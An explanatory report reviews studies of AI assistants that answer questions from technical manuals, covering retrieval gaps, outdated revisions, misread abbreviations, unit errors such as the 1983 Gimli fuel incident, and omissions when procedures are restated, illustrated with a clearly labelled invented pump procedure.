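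The same problem appeared in Ha and Islam's follow-up on a Lycoming aircraft engine, *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026). Their system adds a list of tools to each answer from a table they compiled by hand. When they asked how to remove a cylinder, the search missed the part of the procedure that continued on the next page, but the tool list was complete. A technician might reasonably take the complete list as a sign that the steps were complete too.

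The follow-up came out in September 2026 but still used GPT-4.1 and the same kind of page search, so it doesn't show whether newer models would do better. The closest evidence is in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on news articles, research papers and artificial texts. Some questions needed two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten passages included at least one of the necessary facts for 82 percent of these questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19 percent.

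These percentages measure only the search, so a better model would not change them. It might detect that something is missing and search again, but this test allowed only one search. The information needed to answer a maintenance question is often scattered in the same way, with the steps on one page, the torque in a table elsewhere and the caution in a third place. The 19 percent figure comes from a test on news articles and may not apply to manuals, but a high score for finding one relevant page is weak evidence that a search will find all of them.

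### Similar symptoms, different tasks

Finding the right task is harder when a worker describes only a symptom than when they name a part. Lukens, Bishof and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, studied the symptom case with a 1998 operator's manual for US Army trucks. The manual lists 224 faults, each with its own troubleshooting procedure. GPT-4.1 wrote 300 remarks that a driver might make about these faults, such as that the truck feels sluggish. Each system tested then suggested several faults for each remark, and scored a hit if the right one was among them.

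Semantic search without a language model scored 86.3 percent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, choosing from the list of faults, scored 69.6 percent. Adding retrieved text from the manual lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to between 57.3 and 64.3 percent, depending on how the researchers had prepared the text. The added text seems to have interfered with the model's choice more than it helped.

This is weak evidence that search beats today's language models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old in 2025. GPT-4.1 was also given the manual's text when it wrote the remarks, which probably made their wording easier to match. Search did best on remarks such as "cab does not raise", for which the manual's entry is "Cab Will Not Raise". When the remark described a temperature gauge rising into the red, search suggested faults with "temperature" in their names, while the language model correctly chose "Engine Overheats".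 The result is still a good reason to include plain search in any trial of an assistant, since it costs little to run and might perform best.

Search placed the fault in the right system of the truck, such as the engine or the electrical system, in 95.7 percent of cases, and the language model did so in 87 to 91 percent. Many wrong answers were therefore close to the right one, which makes them more believable.

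In an earlier round, the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list, and more than three-quarters of its suggestions matched no fault in the manual. It tended to name causes. For example, it suggested worn drain valves when told that a lot of water came out of the air tanks, but the manual lists this fault as a large quantity of moisture from the air reservoirs. A worker who accepts the suggested cause may replace a valve without opening the troubleshooting procedure.

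An assistant can also combine several tasks into one answer. For *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management* (2026), Rasaq, Siddula and colleagues loaded 50 airworthiness directives onto a small offline computer with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and asked how to deal with fibreglass insulation catching fire. The model's answer on that computer was to put protective sleeves on the wiring and reroute it, while its answer on a laptop was to rework or replace air ducts. Rasaq and colleagues report that the response mixed corrective actions from several related directives. Larger models would probably do this less often, but the search would still supply the directives together because they resemble each other.

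### Same model, different configuration

Aircraft of the same model start to differ at the factory, because customers choose different equipment and manufacturers keep improving parts during production. These improvements mean that the right procedure can depend on the serial number. *Human Factors Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals* (Chaparro and Groff, 2001) explains that manufacturers usually write a separate manual for each operator of a large, heavily customised aircraft. For a smaller aircraft, one manual may cover every variant, so the technician has to work out which parts apply.

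The aircraft then keeps changing. An operator might pay an outside workshop to install new avionics but not pay the manufacturer to update the manual, and may get only a general supplement with a basic description. An assistant could then search the manufacturer's manual perfectly and still return instructions for equipment that is no longer on the aircraft.

Cutting a document into chunks makes the problem worse, because the statement of what the document covers is often far from the instruction. For example, *Agri-Query* (Gun and Oksanen, 2025) used a fertiliser spreader manual that applies only to machines from a certain machine number and serial number onwards, and divided it into chunks of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). A chunk that size about tightening a nut would probably not include the serial number.

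Banerjee and colleagues studied a similar problem using sets of 11 research papers. Each question identified its paper by an author's name or a few words of the title, and the passage with the answer often contained neither. Restoring the titles and section headings around the retrieved passages raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.474 to 0.566 and GPT-5.5's from 0.500 to 0.539, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with them. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so labelling passages with their source seems sensible but is unproven.

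The Cessna study doesn't show how often an assistant chooses the wrong configuration, because all its questions and pages came from one manual. *RPTune* (2026), a study of AI search in shop catalogues, provides a loose comparison. Of the wrong answers, 8.1 percent were the right product in the wrong variant, and at one shop the share was 27.2 percent. These figures don't measure how common the error is among all answers, and shopping is very different from aircraft maintenance. But the range suggests that the risk depends heavily on how many near-identical variants a collection contains.

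### Superseded revisions

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains why semantic search can't identify which version of a policy is in force, using the example of a limit that changes from 30 days to 60. The old and new texts are almost equally similar to a question about the limit. The same problem would arise if a torque value changed between revisions of a manual.

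In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) tested retrieval with 100 questions about 34 software documents, many of them successive versions of the same text. Ordinary retrieval led to the right answer for 58 percent of the questions, compared with 90 percent for their system, which keeps track of versions. On the 20 questions about the content of a particular version, ordinary retrieval led to 11 right answers and their system to 20. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and the obvious explanation is that their system searched only the version named in the question.

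A technician is unlikely to name the revision, or even the serial number, in a question, so to work in a hangar, this kind of filter would have to take the aircraft's identity from the work order and look up which documents apply to it. Choosing the newest document isn't always safe. Chaparro and Groff note that manufacturers revise procedures for the configuration they know about, which may not suit an aircraft that someone else has modified.

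Deletions are particularly hard to find. Ten of Huwiler and colleagues' questions concerned undocumented changes, such as the removal of a software function. Ordinary retrieval and a more elaborate method got at most one of these right, and the version-tracking system got six. If a manufacturer removes a step because it damages a part, a search can still find the step on the old page, but the new page may not mention it at all.

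Manuals also fall behind the aircraft. According to Chaparro and Groff, manufacturers stopped making changes to a manual three to four weeks before releasing a revision, while engineers continued to alter the design. Manufacturers issued urgent changes as temporary revisions, separate from the main manual. Some operators of old aircraft had let their subscriptions to updates lapse for 20 or 30 years. Electronic delivery has probably shortened some of the delays since 2001, but an assistant adds a step, because someone must re-index the manual after every revision. If they add the new pages without removing the old ones, the search can return either version.

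Even researchers can mix editions of a manual. Gun and Oksanen compared English, French and German versions of the spreader manual as if only the language differed, although their reference list dates the English and French versions June 2021 and the German one June 2024. This may not have affected their results, but a technician could easily overlook the same discrepancy.

### Letting the model read the whole manual

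Many models can now take in hundreds of thousands of words at once, so one could argue that retrieval is becoming unnecessary. In the Cessna study, five pages and a question came to about 3,900 tokens. At that rate, the whole manual would be roughly 750,000 tokens and would fit within GPT-4.1's limit of about a million. Sending it all would cost about $1.50 per question at the study's price, compared with less than a cent for five pages.

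Ha and colleagues considered having the model read the whole document but rejected this because its reasoning would not be transparent. They also found typographical errors in the questions and answers that Claude had written from the manual. The transparency argument is fairly weak, since a model that reads a whole document can still give page or line references. Banerjee and colleagues asked for line references, which made several models' answers about long texts more accurate. The Cessna study itself relied on Claude's reading of the manual for its reference answers, although experts checked them.

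Tests comparing retrieval with supplying the full text have produced mixed results. Gun and Oksanen asked 108 questions about the 165-page spreader manual, and hybrid search clearly beat supplying the full text. However, most of their models were small, and they used different AI judges to mark the two methods. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models did better with the whole book than any model did with retrieval, even when repeated searches were allowed. Accuracy generally fell as the books got longer. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison on research papers, all five leading models also did better with the full text, including GPT-5.5 (0.671 against 0.539) and Opus 4.6 (0.697 against 0.566).

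The type of question may explain part of this disagreement. Answerable spreader questions typically had their answers in one place, which suits search. The strength of the model probably matters too. For a single manual that fits within the limit, a strong recent model that reads everything should miss fewer pages than one that gets five pages from a single search. Its input would have included the antenna procedure and the GIA63 caution. That it would miss fewer pages is still a prediction, since the supporting tests used novels and research papers, not manuals.

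Many document collections are far too large for this. The 34,000-page set on webAI's iPad would be about 26 million tokens at the Cessna rate, so a search would still have to narrow it down. Repeated searching is a reasonable compromise, and in *SagaScale* it worked better than a single search for nearly all the models.

Reading the whole manual also doesn't establish whether it applies. A model that reads all 961 pages of the July 2007 manual can't learn from it about a later revision, an airworthiness directive or a radio installed last year. Adding those documents supplies the missing information but creates conflicts between instructions, and the model must then decide which one takes precedence. That can depend on the aircraft's serial number and modification history, which may not be in any of the documents.

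Models can also overlook part of a text they are given. When an answer depended on two passages in a long text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main passage 65 percent of the time and the other only 21 percent. GPT-5 cited each at least 95 percent of the time, so this weakness varies a lot between models. Most models also did worse when the text contradicted common knowledge, which is a concern when a machine has an unusual procedure.

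Some questions have no answer in the manual. Half of Gun and Oksanen's questions were like this, including whether a tractor's linkage pin could be aluminium. Even with hybrid search, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate model they tested, answered about 11 of these 54 questions instead of responding that the manual didn't contain the information.

### What a worker can look for

None of these tests measured whether workers notice retrieval failures, but the failed cases suggest some signs they could notice. Instructions for the wrong task are usually the easiest to recognise, provided the worker opens the cited page, because its heading will name a different part or job. In the antenna case, the sign was visible in the answer itself, which included a statement that it was based on figures and diagrams. That is a strange source for a removal procedure in a manual that normally gives the steps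 in words.

Signs of missing pages tend to appear at the beginning or end of the cited page. Its numbering may start at step 4, or its last step may leave the part half installed. It may also refer to a figure that the assistant didn't provide. But the GIA63 procedure resumes after two figures, so a worker who turned only one page could think it had ended. Reading on to the next section heading is safer.

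When an AI assistant relies on a superseded instruction, its answer can match the cited page, and the page can have the right title and a complete set of steps. The worker can detect the problem only by comparing the page's revision date with the current revision and checking for temporary revisions and directives that change the instruction.

A worker can sometimes tell from the machine that an instruction is for a different configuration, for instance if it mentions four screws and there are six. If the parts look the same and only the torque differs, there may be no visible sign, and the worker has to compare the aircraft's serial number and modification records with the coverage stated in the document. The worker can do this if the assistant gives the document, page, revision and applicable serial numbers with each answer. If it gives only the steps, the worker has to find the page first.

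## Reading terms, abbreviations, numbers and units

After retrieval supplies a page, the model still has to interpret its words, abbreviations and numbers. Engineers write these pages for colleagues who already know the vocabulary, so they leave a lot unexplained. A model trained mostly on ordinary text can produce a fluent answer from the right page and still get a term wrong.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *CAMB*, tested language models with material that included fault entries from airliner manuals. In one entry, the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust automatically, "does not arm", and one symptom is that the arm light on the "mcp" stays off. Arming a system makes it ready to engage but does not engage it. The MCP here is the mode control panel, where pilots set the autopilot, but in an engine manual the same letters can mean maximum continuous power. A model has to choose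 between such meanings from the surrounding words, and a worker's short question may contain few of them.

The opposite problem is one part with several names, such as a washer that another manufacturer calls a spacer. Bentley (2016), writing for an aviation training firm, lists both problems among the common difficulties with maintenance documents. Some notation is even harder to interpret because it doesn't look technical. In some nuclear documents, for example, square brackets around a number change its meaning, though they look like ordinary punctuation.

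### Five failures with one plant's documents

In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of misreading at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. An uprate is permission to run a reactor at higher power. Applying for one requires facts from thousands of pages, and the team wanted to know whether an AI assistant could help engineers draft the application.

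They used 20 documents about the Joseph M. Farley plant, totalling 6,662 pages. These included the plant's safety analysis report, the technical specifications that set its operating limits, and standard explanatory text that the regulator publishes for plants of the same general design. The team then asked the assistant questions to see whether it could reproduce the facts in one sentence from Farley's real application.

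The sentence was about the containment (the strong building that holds in steam and radioactive material after an accident) and the spray system that cools it. The failures all came from Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model from 2024. It had instructions to answer "I don't know" if unsure and not to invent information.

| Failure type | Question | Text from retrieval | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | What is the containment's peak design pressure? | Standard text for many plants | 55 psig, but Farley's value is 54 |
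| Wrong interpretation | "Peak design pressure containment" | The right page of Farley's safety report | 54 psig, credited to a table that doesn't contain it |
| Internal knowledge | Does the spray keep pressure below the design value? | Irrelevant text | A plausible explanation with no source in the documents |
| Hallucination | Does the spray raise or lower peak pressure in a LOCA or MSLB? | Standard text on containment pressure | It lowers it (correct), with an invented meaning for MSLB |
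| Refusal | What does MSLB mean? | Irrelevant text | "I don't know" |

Mapes and colleagues gave only one example of each type and reworded some questions to bring out a different failure, so their study shows that these errors can happen but not how often. The baseline question, which the assistant answered correctly, was also very easy because it repeated a sentence from the documents almost word for word.

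In the first failure, the standard text gave the design pressure as "[55] psig" (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). Mapes and colleagues say the brackets probably mark values that each plant should replace with its own. The model dropped the brackets and gave 55 psig as Farley's design pressure. Mapes and colleagues classify this as a retrieval failure because the safety report has the right number. It was arguably also a reading failure, because an engineer who knew the convention would have seen from the brackets alone that 55 might not apply.

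The error is only one psi, but it is in the unsafe direction because it overstates the building's design strength. Another bracketed value could differ much more from the plant's own. Removing the standard text from the collection would prevent these errors, but the team had included it because it contains facts that the other documents don't. It might be safer to keep the text and have the assistant label any bracketed number as a placeholder.

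MSLB stands for main steam line break, a rupture in one of the large pipes that carry steam to the turbine. Phi-3-small expanded it as "Minor Stationary Leak", which has no word for the B and makes a serious accident sound trivial. The model still answered the question correctly, because the spray lowers the pressure. An engineer who wanted only that fact might not look closely at the expansion.

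When asked only what MSLB means, the same model answered that it didn't know. A model may be more likely to invent a meaning for an abbreviation that is incidental to the question, but one trial of each kind of question can't establish this, and the retrieved text also differed between the two. The definition was on page 6.2-31 of the safety report, where a plain text search would have found it. Mapes and colleagues count the refusal as a failure, which makes sense for someone drafting an application, but for a worker about to open a valve it was a better outcome than an invented meaning.

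The error of citing the wrong table is subtler. The retrieved sentence, on page 6.2-6, compared a calculated peak pressure with the design pressure of 54 psig, "as shown in table 6.2-6". The model answered that the table gives the design pressure, but it doesn't. Mapes and colleagues conclude that the model should have cited the page instead.

The sentence mentions the table and is ambiguous about which pressure the table shows, so a person could misread it the same way. The model may not have confused a page with a table, even though the matching numbers make it look that way. The value was correct, so the harm would come when someone checked it. A worker who opened the table to confirm 54 might reject a correct answer or use a different pressure found there.

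The answer based on internal knowledge was broadly right, since page 6.2-37 of the safety report describes the spray's function in similar terms. But the engineer could not tell that it came from the model's training and not from Farley's documents.

### What models know about technical terms

Phi-3-small is weak by current standards, and a strong 2026 model would very probably know what MSLB means. But a plant can't always use the strongest model. Mapes and colleagues ran Phi-3-small locally because some plant data can't go to an outside company's servers.

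A more recent test had the same constraint. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that runs offline on one workstation, on 14 papers from an engineering fundamentals exam that prospective US reactor operators took until 2021. The pass mark is 80 percent.

On its own, the model answered 51.94 percent of the 697 questions correctly and passed no papers. Retrieval from government handbooks raised its score to 64.56 percent at best, but it still passed none. After the researchers trained it further on about 3,600 exam questions with worked explanations, it scored 79.77 percent with retrieval and passed 8 papers. The lowest score may partly reflect formatting, because any reply without a recognisable answer letter counted as wrong. Even so, retrieval helped less than the extra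 training did. The exam leaves out each plant's technical specifications and emergency procedures, so a pass would not show that a model can read those documents.

Zhang and colleagues' CAMB benchmark for aircraft maintenance has seven tasks, with scores given as percentages. They tested models released between September 2024 and July 2025, including Claude Opus 4 and several Chinese models.

| Task | Best score | Claude Opus 4 |
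|---|---|---|
| Assign a passage to its chapter | 94.94 (Qwen3-235B-Instruct) | 92.01 |
| Decide whether a fault matches a manual entry or description | 86.92 (DeepSeek-R1) | 82.07 |
| Name the faulty aircraft system | 84 (Kimi-K2) | 71 |
| Translate English terms and passages into Chinese | 71.12 (Kimi-K2) | 69.01 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 68.87 (Qwen3-235B-Instruct) | 63.81 |
| Open questions about maintenance | 61.88 (Qwen3-235B-Instruct) | 44.80 |
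| Suggest the next causes in a real fault | 58 (Qwen3-235B-Instruct) | 36 |

The models were good at recognising what a passage was about but much weaker on specific facts. One multiple-choice question was about where a power control component labelled 1VE is installed. Without the manual, a model can only recall the location or guess, and reasoning doesn't help much. Qwen3-235B scored slightly lower when it reasoned step by step than when it answered immediately.

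Results also varied by aircraft. The best model overall scored 82.45 percent on mechanical questions about the Airbus A320, one of the most common airliners, but 54.39 percent on those about the Hawker 800XP business jet. The A320 probably appears far more often in training text, though its questions may also have been easier. A company that tests an assistant on a common aircraft may therefore get worse results on a rare one.

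Two of the CAMB scores need particular care. In the matching task, three of every four pairs were false matches, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 75 percent. Eight of the 13 models scored lower, which means they often accepted an entry that was merely similar to the right one. The translation score barely measures whether terms are correct, because it counts a translation as correct even if its wording overlaps only very slightly with the reference, so a sentence with one badly wrong term could easily pass.

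*LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test of 2,480 questions, each with six options, in which a model had to choose every correct option and no others. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 50.75 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.37 percent and GPT-4o 44.00 percent. The hardest subject was materials, such as titanium alloys, coatings and lubricants, on which GPT-4o scored 32 percent.

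Liu and colleagues also gave one point for each correct option and subtracted three for each wrong one. Three of the 11 models averaged below zero on materials. But a Gemini model wrote the questions, and experts reviewed only about 300, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. One version of Gemini scored 12.82 percent overall, mainly because the scoring software couldn't read most of its replies.

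*CAMB* and the manufacturing test both used models that are now old. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) included newer models in a test of 300 multiple-choice questions about aviation rules and airport ground operations. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 82.7 percent, compared with roughly 75 percent for the leading models of early 2025. Aviation professionals scored around 95 percent, but that estimate comes from a small, informal quiz at a conference. The test does not cover maintenance, and the models had no documents to consult.

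Some apparent errors in *Pre-Flight* were mistakes in the answer key. One concerned the definition of "operational control", which sounds like an everyday phrase but has a fixed meaning in US regulations. After Brooker and Hughes corrected the key, all but one model answered that question correctly. Brooker and Hughes also want experts to recheck a question about the difference between a clearway and a stopway, both of which are areas beyond the end of a runway. An aircraft can climb out over a clearway, whereas a stopway must be able to support an aircraft that abandons its take-off.

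So models can interpret official terms correctly, at least those in widely published rules. Their answers to another question, about where ground staff must place a safety cone when an aircraft arrives, are more worrying for anyone who relies on a local procedure. The source manual required a cone under the tail, but nearly all the models chose the wingtips, which is common practice elsewhere. They answered without the manual, so they had no access to this airport's rule.

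Better general training can't fix that, because the local meaning may never appear in public text. In *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025), all seven models scored below 0.3 out of 1 on factual questions that depended on a company's internal knowledge. A newer model will know more public abbreviations, but the plant will still have to supply its own names for its pumps.

### The same quantity in different units

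Unit conversion should be easier, because the correct conversion is certain. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested five open-weight systems on simple length and volume problems, restating quantities in a smaller unit, such as 200 centimetres for 2 metres, but still asking for the answer in the original unit.

Four systems stayed close to their normal accuracy, but Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0 to 69.9 percent, and 265 of its roughly 300 wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. Writing decimals as fractions, such as 1/2 for 0.5, also lowered scores, by 9 percentage points for Mistral Small 4 and by 6 to 8 for the three Qwen systems. This is relevant to aircraft manuals, which often give sizes in fractions of an inch.

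The first scoring program in this test also made errors, rejecting many correct answers because it couldn't read numbers written in the form 8.23 × 10³. A company that uses software to check an assistant's numbers could easily have the same problem.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models compare amounts such as 110 cm and 1.2 m using rough cues from the numbers and units, instead of first converting both exactly. Their accuracy drops when the two amounts are nearly equal. This weakness matters because operators are most likely to ask whether a reading is within its limit when it is close to that limit.

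Models can also make mistakes when the unit changes in the middle of a calculation. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models half-finished solutions to school maths problems. The solutions were correct but changed units partway, for example from minutes to seconds. Even mid-sized models lost more than 5 percent of their accuracy. Unit changes remained difficult for models of all sizes, whereas larger models handled plain arithmetic errors in the solutions much better than small ones did.

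An assistant with a calculator can avoid most arithmetic errors, but the calculator won't detect a wrong conversion factor. The model still has to choose the correct factor and identify the unit of the result.

### How a fuel error passed two checks

People made this mistake long before language models existed. On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel on its way from Montreal to Edmonton. The captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed it without engine power on a disused military runway at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone survived.

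The Board of Inquiry's *The Factual Circumstances of the Accident* (1985) describes how an Air Canada 767 left with about half the fuel its crew expected. The cockpit fuel gauges were blank, so staff measured the depth of fuel in the tanks with sticks and used a table to convert centimetres to litres. They then had to convert litres to weight. The airline had always calculated fuel weight in pounds, but its new 767s used kilograms.

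The conversion factor they received was 1.77, which is the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds. In kilograms it is about 0.8. At Ottawa, where the flight stopped on the way, the tanks held about 11,430 litres:

- The calculation was 11,430 × 1.77 = about 20,200, and the crew took the result to be kilograms.
- The result was really 20,200 pounds, and 20,200 ÷ 2.2 = about 9,200 kilograms.

Pilots and maintenance staff did the calculation together in Montreal and again in Ottawa. Both times they used 1.77 and overlooked its unit. Repeating a multiplication can catch an arithmetic slip but not a wrong factor. The Ottawa check was therefore not independent of the Montreal one, even though it included a new measurement of the fuel.

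They also had good reason to trust the number, since it was correct for the rest of the fleet. Its label made the error harder to see. The aviation industry called the factor "specific gravity", which properly means how heavy a substance is compared with water and has no unit. Jet fuel has a specific gravity of about 0.8, so it floats on water. A value of 1.77 would make it much heavier than water. If the form had labelled the factor "pounds per litre", someone calculating in kilograms would have been more likely to notice the mismatch.

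*Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) calls it "paramount" that Air Canada use a single standard unit throughout the airline, and treats the choice of unit as less important. It also recommends sticks that read directly in kilograms and that the people who deliver the fuel separately confirm the load. The airline had already removed "specific gravity" from its fuel form by the time of the recommendations.

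An AI assistant could repeat this error without hallucinating if its documents cover the older aircraft, because they would contain the 1.77 figure. A worker who asks the assistant to check the calculation may get the same factor again. A better check would compare the result with something that doesn't depend on the factor, such as a working gauge. Always giving the unit and the aircraft type next to the number would also help, though nobody has shown that workers would notice a mismatch.

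### Controlled English and glossaries

Aircraft manufacturers have tried to reduce ambiguity since the 1980s by writing manuals in a controlled language, now called Simplified Technical English. Its approved vocabulary and strict grammar rules are meant to give each word one meaning and one grammatical role. *Automatic Generation of Technical Documentation* gives the example that writers must use "Do a test on the power supply" rather than "Test the power supply", so that "test" is always a noun.

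Controlled English helps human readers. In *Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (1996), 175 working technicians took a comprehension test on job instructions in either Simplified English or ordinary English. Technicians understood the Simplified English significantly better, especially when the instructions were difficult or the reader was not a native English speaker. Changing the layout made no difference.

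*Simplifying the Technicalities* (Werfelman, 2007) describes research that included surveys of 941 maintenance staff in Asia, Europe, Latin America and the United States. Language errors tended to involve complex instructions in a badly designed English document, a reader with limited English who didn't know the task well, and time pressure. Such a reader has good reason to ask an assistant to simplify or translate the document, but would find it hard to notice if the assistant changed a technical term.

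The effect of controlled English on language models is largely unknown. It should help in principle, because a word with only one permitted meaning leaves less to infer, and consistent part names make searching easier. But models learn mostly from ordinary English, in which "arm" and "test" have many uses, so they may not apply the restricted meanings. An assistant that rewrites the text in its own words can also bring back the ambiguity that the manual's writers removed. It would be fairly easy to test the effect by comparing a model's answers about the same procedures written in controlled and ordinary English.

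Controlled English would not have prevented the MSLB error either, because the assistant needed to know what the letters stood for. A plant glossary is a more direct remedy. *Improving Reliability of Large Language Models for Nuclear Power Plant Diagnostics* (Agarwal, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides from Idaho National Laboratory, illustrates the problem with the abbreviation CWS. A chatbot without plant documents might take it to mean "Central Weather Service", while one with them can identify it as the circulating water system.

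Supplying documents raised the factual accuracy of one model's answers from 30 to 71 percent, as measured by a program that checks individual facts. The improvement is large, but the test had only five questions. It suggests that local documents help a model with local terms, but the documents were papers and work orders, so it is unclear how much a glossary alone would help.

A glossary works best if the system looks up every abbreviation in each question by exact match and gives the definitions to the model. Semantic search is a poor choice because it missed the definition of MSLB even when the question was only about that term. The glossary also has to record which manual or system each meaning belongs to. If MCP has two entries and it's unclear from the question which one applies, the assistant should ask the worker before answering.

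## Restating steps, conditions and warnings

An AI assistant's answer is usually shorter than the page it draws on and worded differently. The rewording can change what the procedure requires, even when the assistant has found the right page and interpreted every term correctly. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests with household instructions, laboratory protocols and medical notes, so applying it to pumps and aircraft takes some inference.

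### Eight restatement errors

The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Procedure | Faulty restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped step | Switch off the power, remove the cover and replace the fuse. | Remove the cover and replace the fuse. |
| Changed order | Vent the tank, then open the hatch. | Open the hatch and vent the tank. |
| Lost condition | Top up the coolant unless the engine is hot. | Top up the coolant. |
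| Reversed negative | Do not reuse the seal. | Reuse the seal. |
| Softened requirement | You must test the air before entering. | You should test the air before entering. |
| Late warning | Warning: the spring is under tension. Remove the clip. | Remove the clip. Warning: the spring is under tension. |
| Blended procedures | Fill gearbox A to the upper mark. | Fill gearbox A to the lower mark (the instruction for gearbox B). |
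| Added step | Fit the new gasket dry. | Apply sealant and fit the new gasket. |

One answer can contain several of these errors. The antenna answer that left out the MASTER switch also reordered the steps, although the model never received the right page.

Many procedures use "must" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. If an assistant changes "must" to "should" when restating an instruction to test the air, a worker who knows this convention could think the test is optional and skip it.

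Blending and adding are more likely when the model can draw on related material from the retrieved text or its training. Hildebrandt (2026) argues in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* that retrieval supplies material but does not control how the model uses it. A model might blend a retrieved paragraph with assumptions about the plant, or assume that a procedure contains a step it has not seen. Hildebrandt did not test how often this happens, but Mapes and colleagues recorded a case in which a model answered from its general knowledge when the retrieved text was irrelevant.

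### A pump procedure and four faulty versions

The following procedure is invented for illustration and is not for use on a real pump. The pump moves caustic soda solution, which burns skin and eyes.

1. Stop the pump, switch off its electrical supply and lock the switch.
2. Close and lock the suction valve and the discharge valve.
3. Open the drain valve and leave it open until the job is finished.
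4. Flush the casing with water for ten minutes, then shut off the water.
5. Wait until the drain stops flowing, then read the casing pressure gauge.
6. If the gauge reads above zero, do not continue. Tell the supervisor.

WARNING: Caustic can spray from the joint and cause blindness. Put on a face shield and chemical suit before loosening any bolt.

7. Loosen the bolts on the far side of the cover first, so that any spray goes away from you.
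8. Remove the remaining bolts and lift off the cover.

An assistant might shorten the middle of this to "Flush for ten minutes, wait for the drain to stop, put on your face shield and suit, and loosen the far bolts first." That version omits the condition in step 6 and the gauge reading it depends on. It would work on most days, but if solids have blocked the drain and a valve is leaking, the drain stops flowing while the casing is still under pressure. Only the gauge shows this, so a worker who isn't told to check it loosens the bolts and caustic sprays out.

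Another answer might give all eight steps correctly and finish with "Safety note: caustic can spray from the joint, so wear a face shield and chemical suit." Someone who reads the whole answer before starting would see the warning in time, but someone who carries out each step as they read it would reach the note after lifting off the cover.

The assistant could also change the order of the steps, as in "Open the drain and flush the casing, then close and lock the suction and discharge valves." The pump is still connected to full pipes when the drain opens, so caustic pours through it during the flush. Some caustic may remain in the casing after the valves close, and the gauge could still read zero later.

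Finally, an assistant might add an instruction that seems sensible: "Once the gauge reads zero, close the drain to prevent spills, then loosen the bolts." Closing the drain contradicts step 3. With the drain closed, a slow leak through one of the valves can fill the casing and put it under pressure again after the worker has checked the gauge.

### Omissions leave nothing to inspect

The first two faulty versions contain no false sentences. A check of whether the procedure supports each sentence of the answer would pass the version without the gauge, and probably the one with the late warning too.

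Medicine has more experience with this problem because hospitals already use language models to summarise patient records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) reports that evaluations now find omissions are the most common failure in these summaries.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, explain that missing information leaves no words in the summary to inspect, so their method starts from the source. It changes one fact there, for example "ten minutes" to "thirty" in the pump procedure, and calculates how likely a model would be to write the existing summary from the altered text. The change should make that summary much less likely if the summary includes the fact, and should make little difference if the summary omits it.

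Some automatic checks are designed to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces one developer's instructions for an AI judge that checks clinical notes. The judge must not flag information that came up in the conversation but is missing from the note. This is understandable for a clinical note, which has to leave out much of what people said, but a judge with the same instructions would accept a pump procedure that was missing step 6.

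Warnings can also disappear before the model starts writing. *PADME* (2025) describes a system that converts written procedures into decision graphs for software agents. The system first filters out "non-actionable" content, such as legal disclaimers and commentary. A filter like this could plausibly remove the warning that caustic can spray from a joint, because it contains no instruction.

People miss omissions too. *CARE* (2026) describes a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which clinicians working without help found 50.4 percent of the omissions in AI-written medical summaries. With software that marked possible omissions, they found 60.3 percent themselves. Omissions should be easier to find in an answer based on a short numbered procedure than in a summary of a long patient record, but only if the technician has the procedure open.

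### Putting steps in order

*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of everyday instructions. The table shows the percentage each model got right on four of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the missing step from four options | 73.6 | 78.2 | 26.3 |
| Find a step swapped in from another procedure | 66.5 | 71.1 | 48.0 |
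| Put shuffled steps in the right order | 63.0 | 58.7 | 16.0 |
| Write a workable procedure from the goal alone | 92.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored barely above chance (25 percent) on missing steps. The newer models are clearly better on every task, though some of the difference is probably due to their size.

GPT-5.6 Sol's ordering score was 86.8 percent for procedures with two steps and 33.1 percent for those with nine or more. Nine steps is not many in maintenance, but the low score partly reflects strict scoring. One wrong position makes the whole answer wrong, even though some steps can go in either order without harm. Some of the reference orders may also be arbitrary or mistaken, as suggested by a strong model's 13 percent failure rate on two-step procedures, which have only two possible orders. A measure that gives credit for a nearly correct order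 fell only from 86.8 to 76.6.

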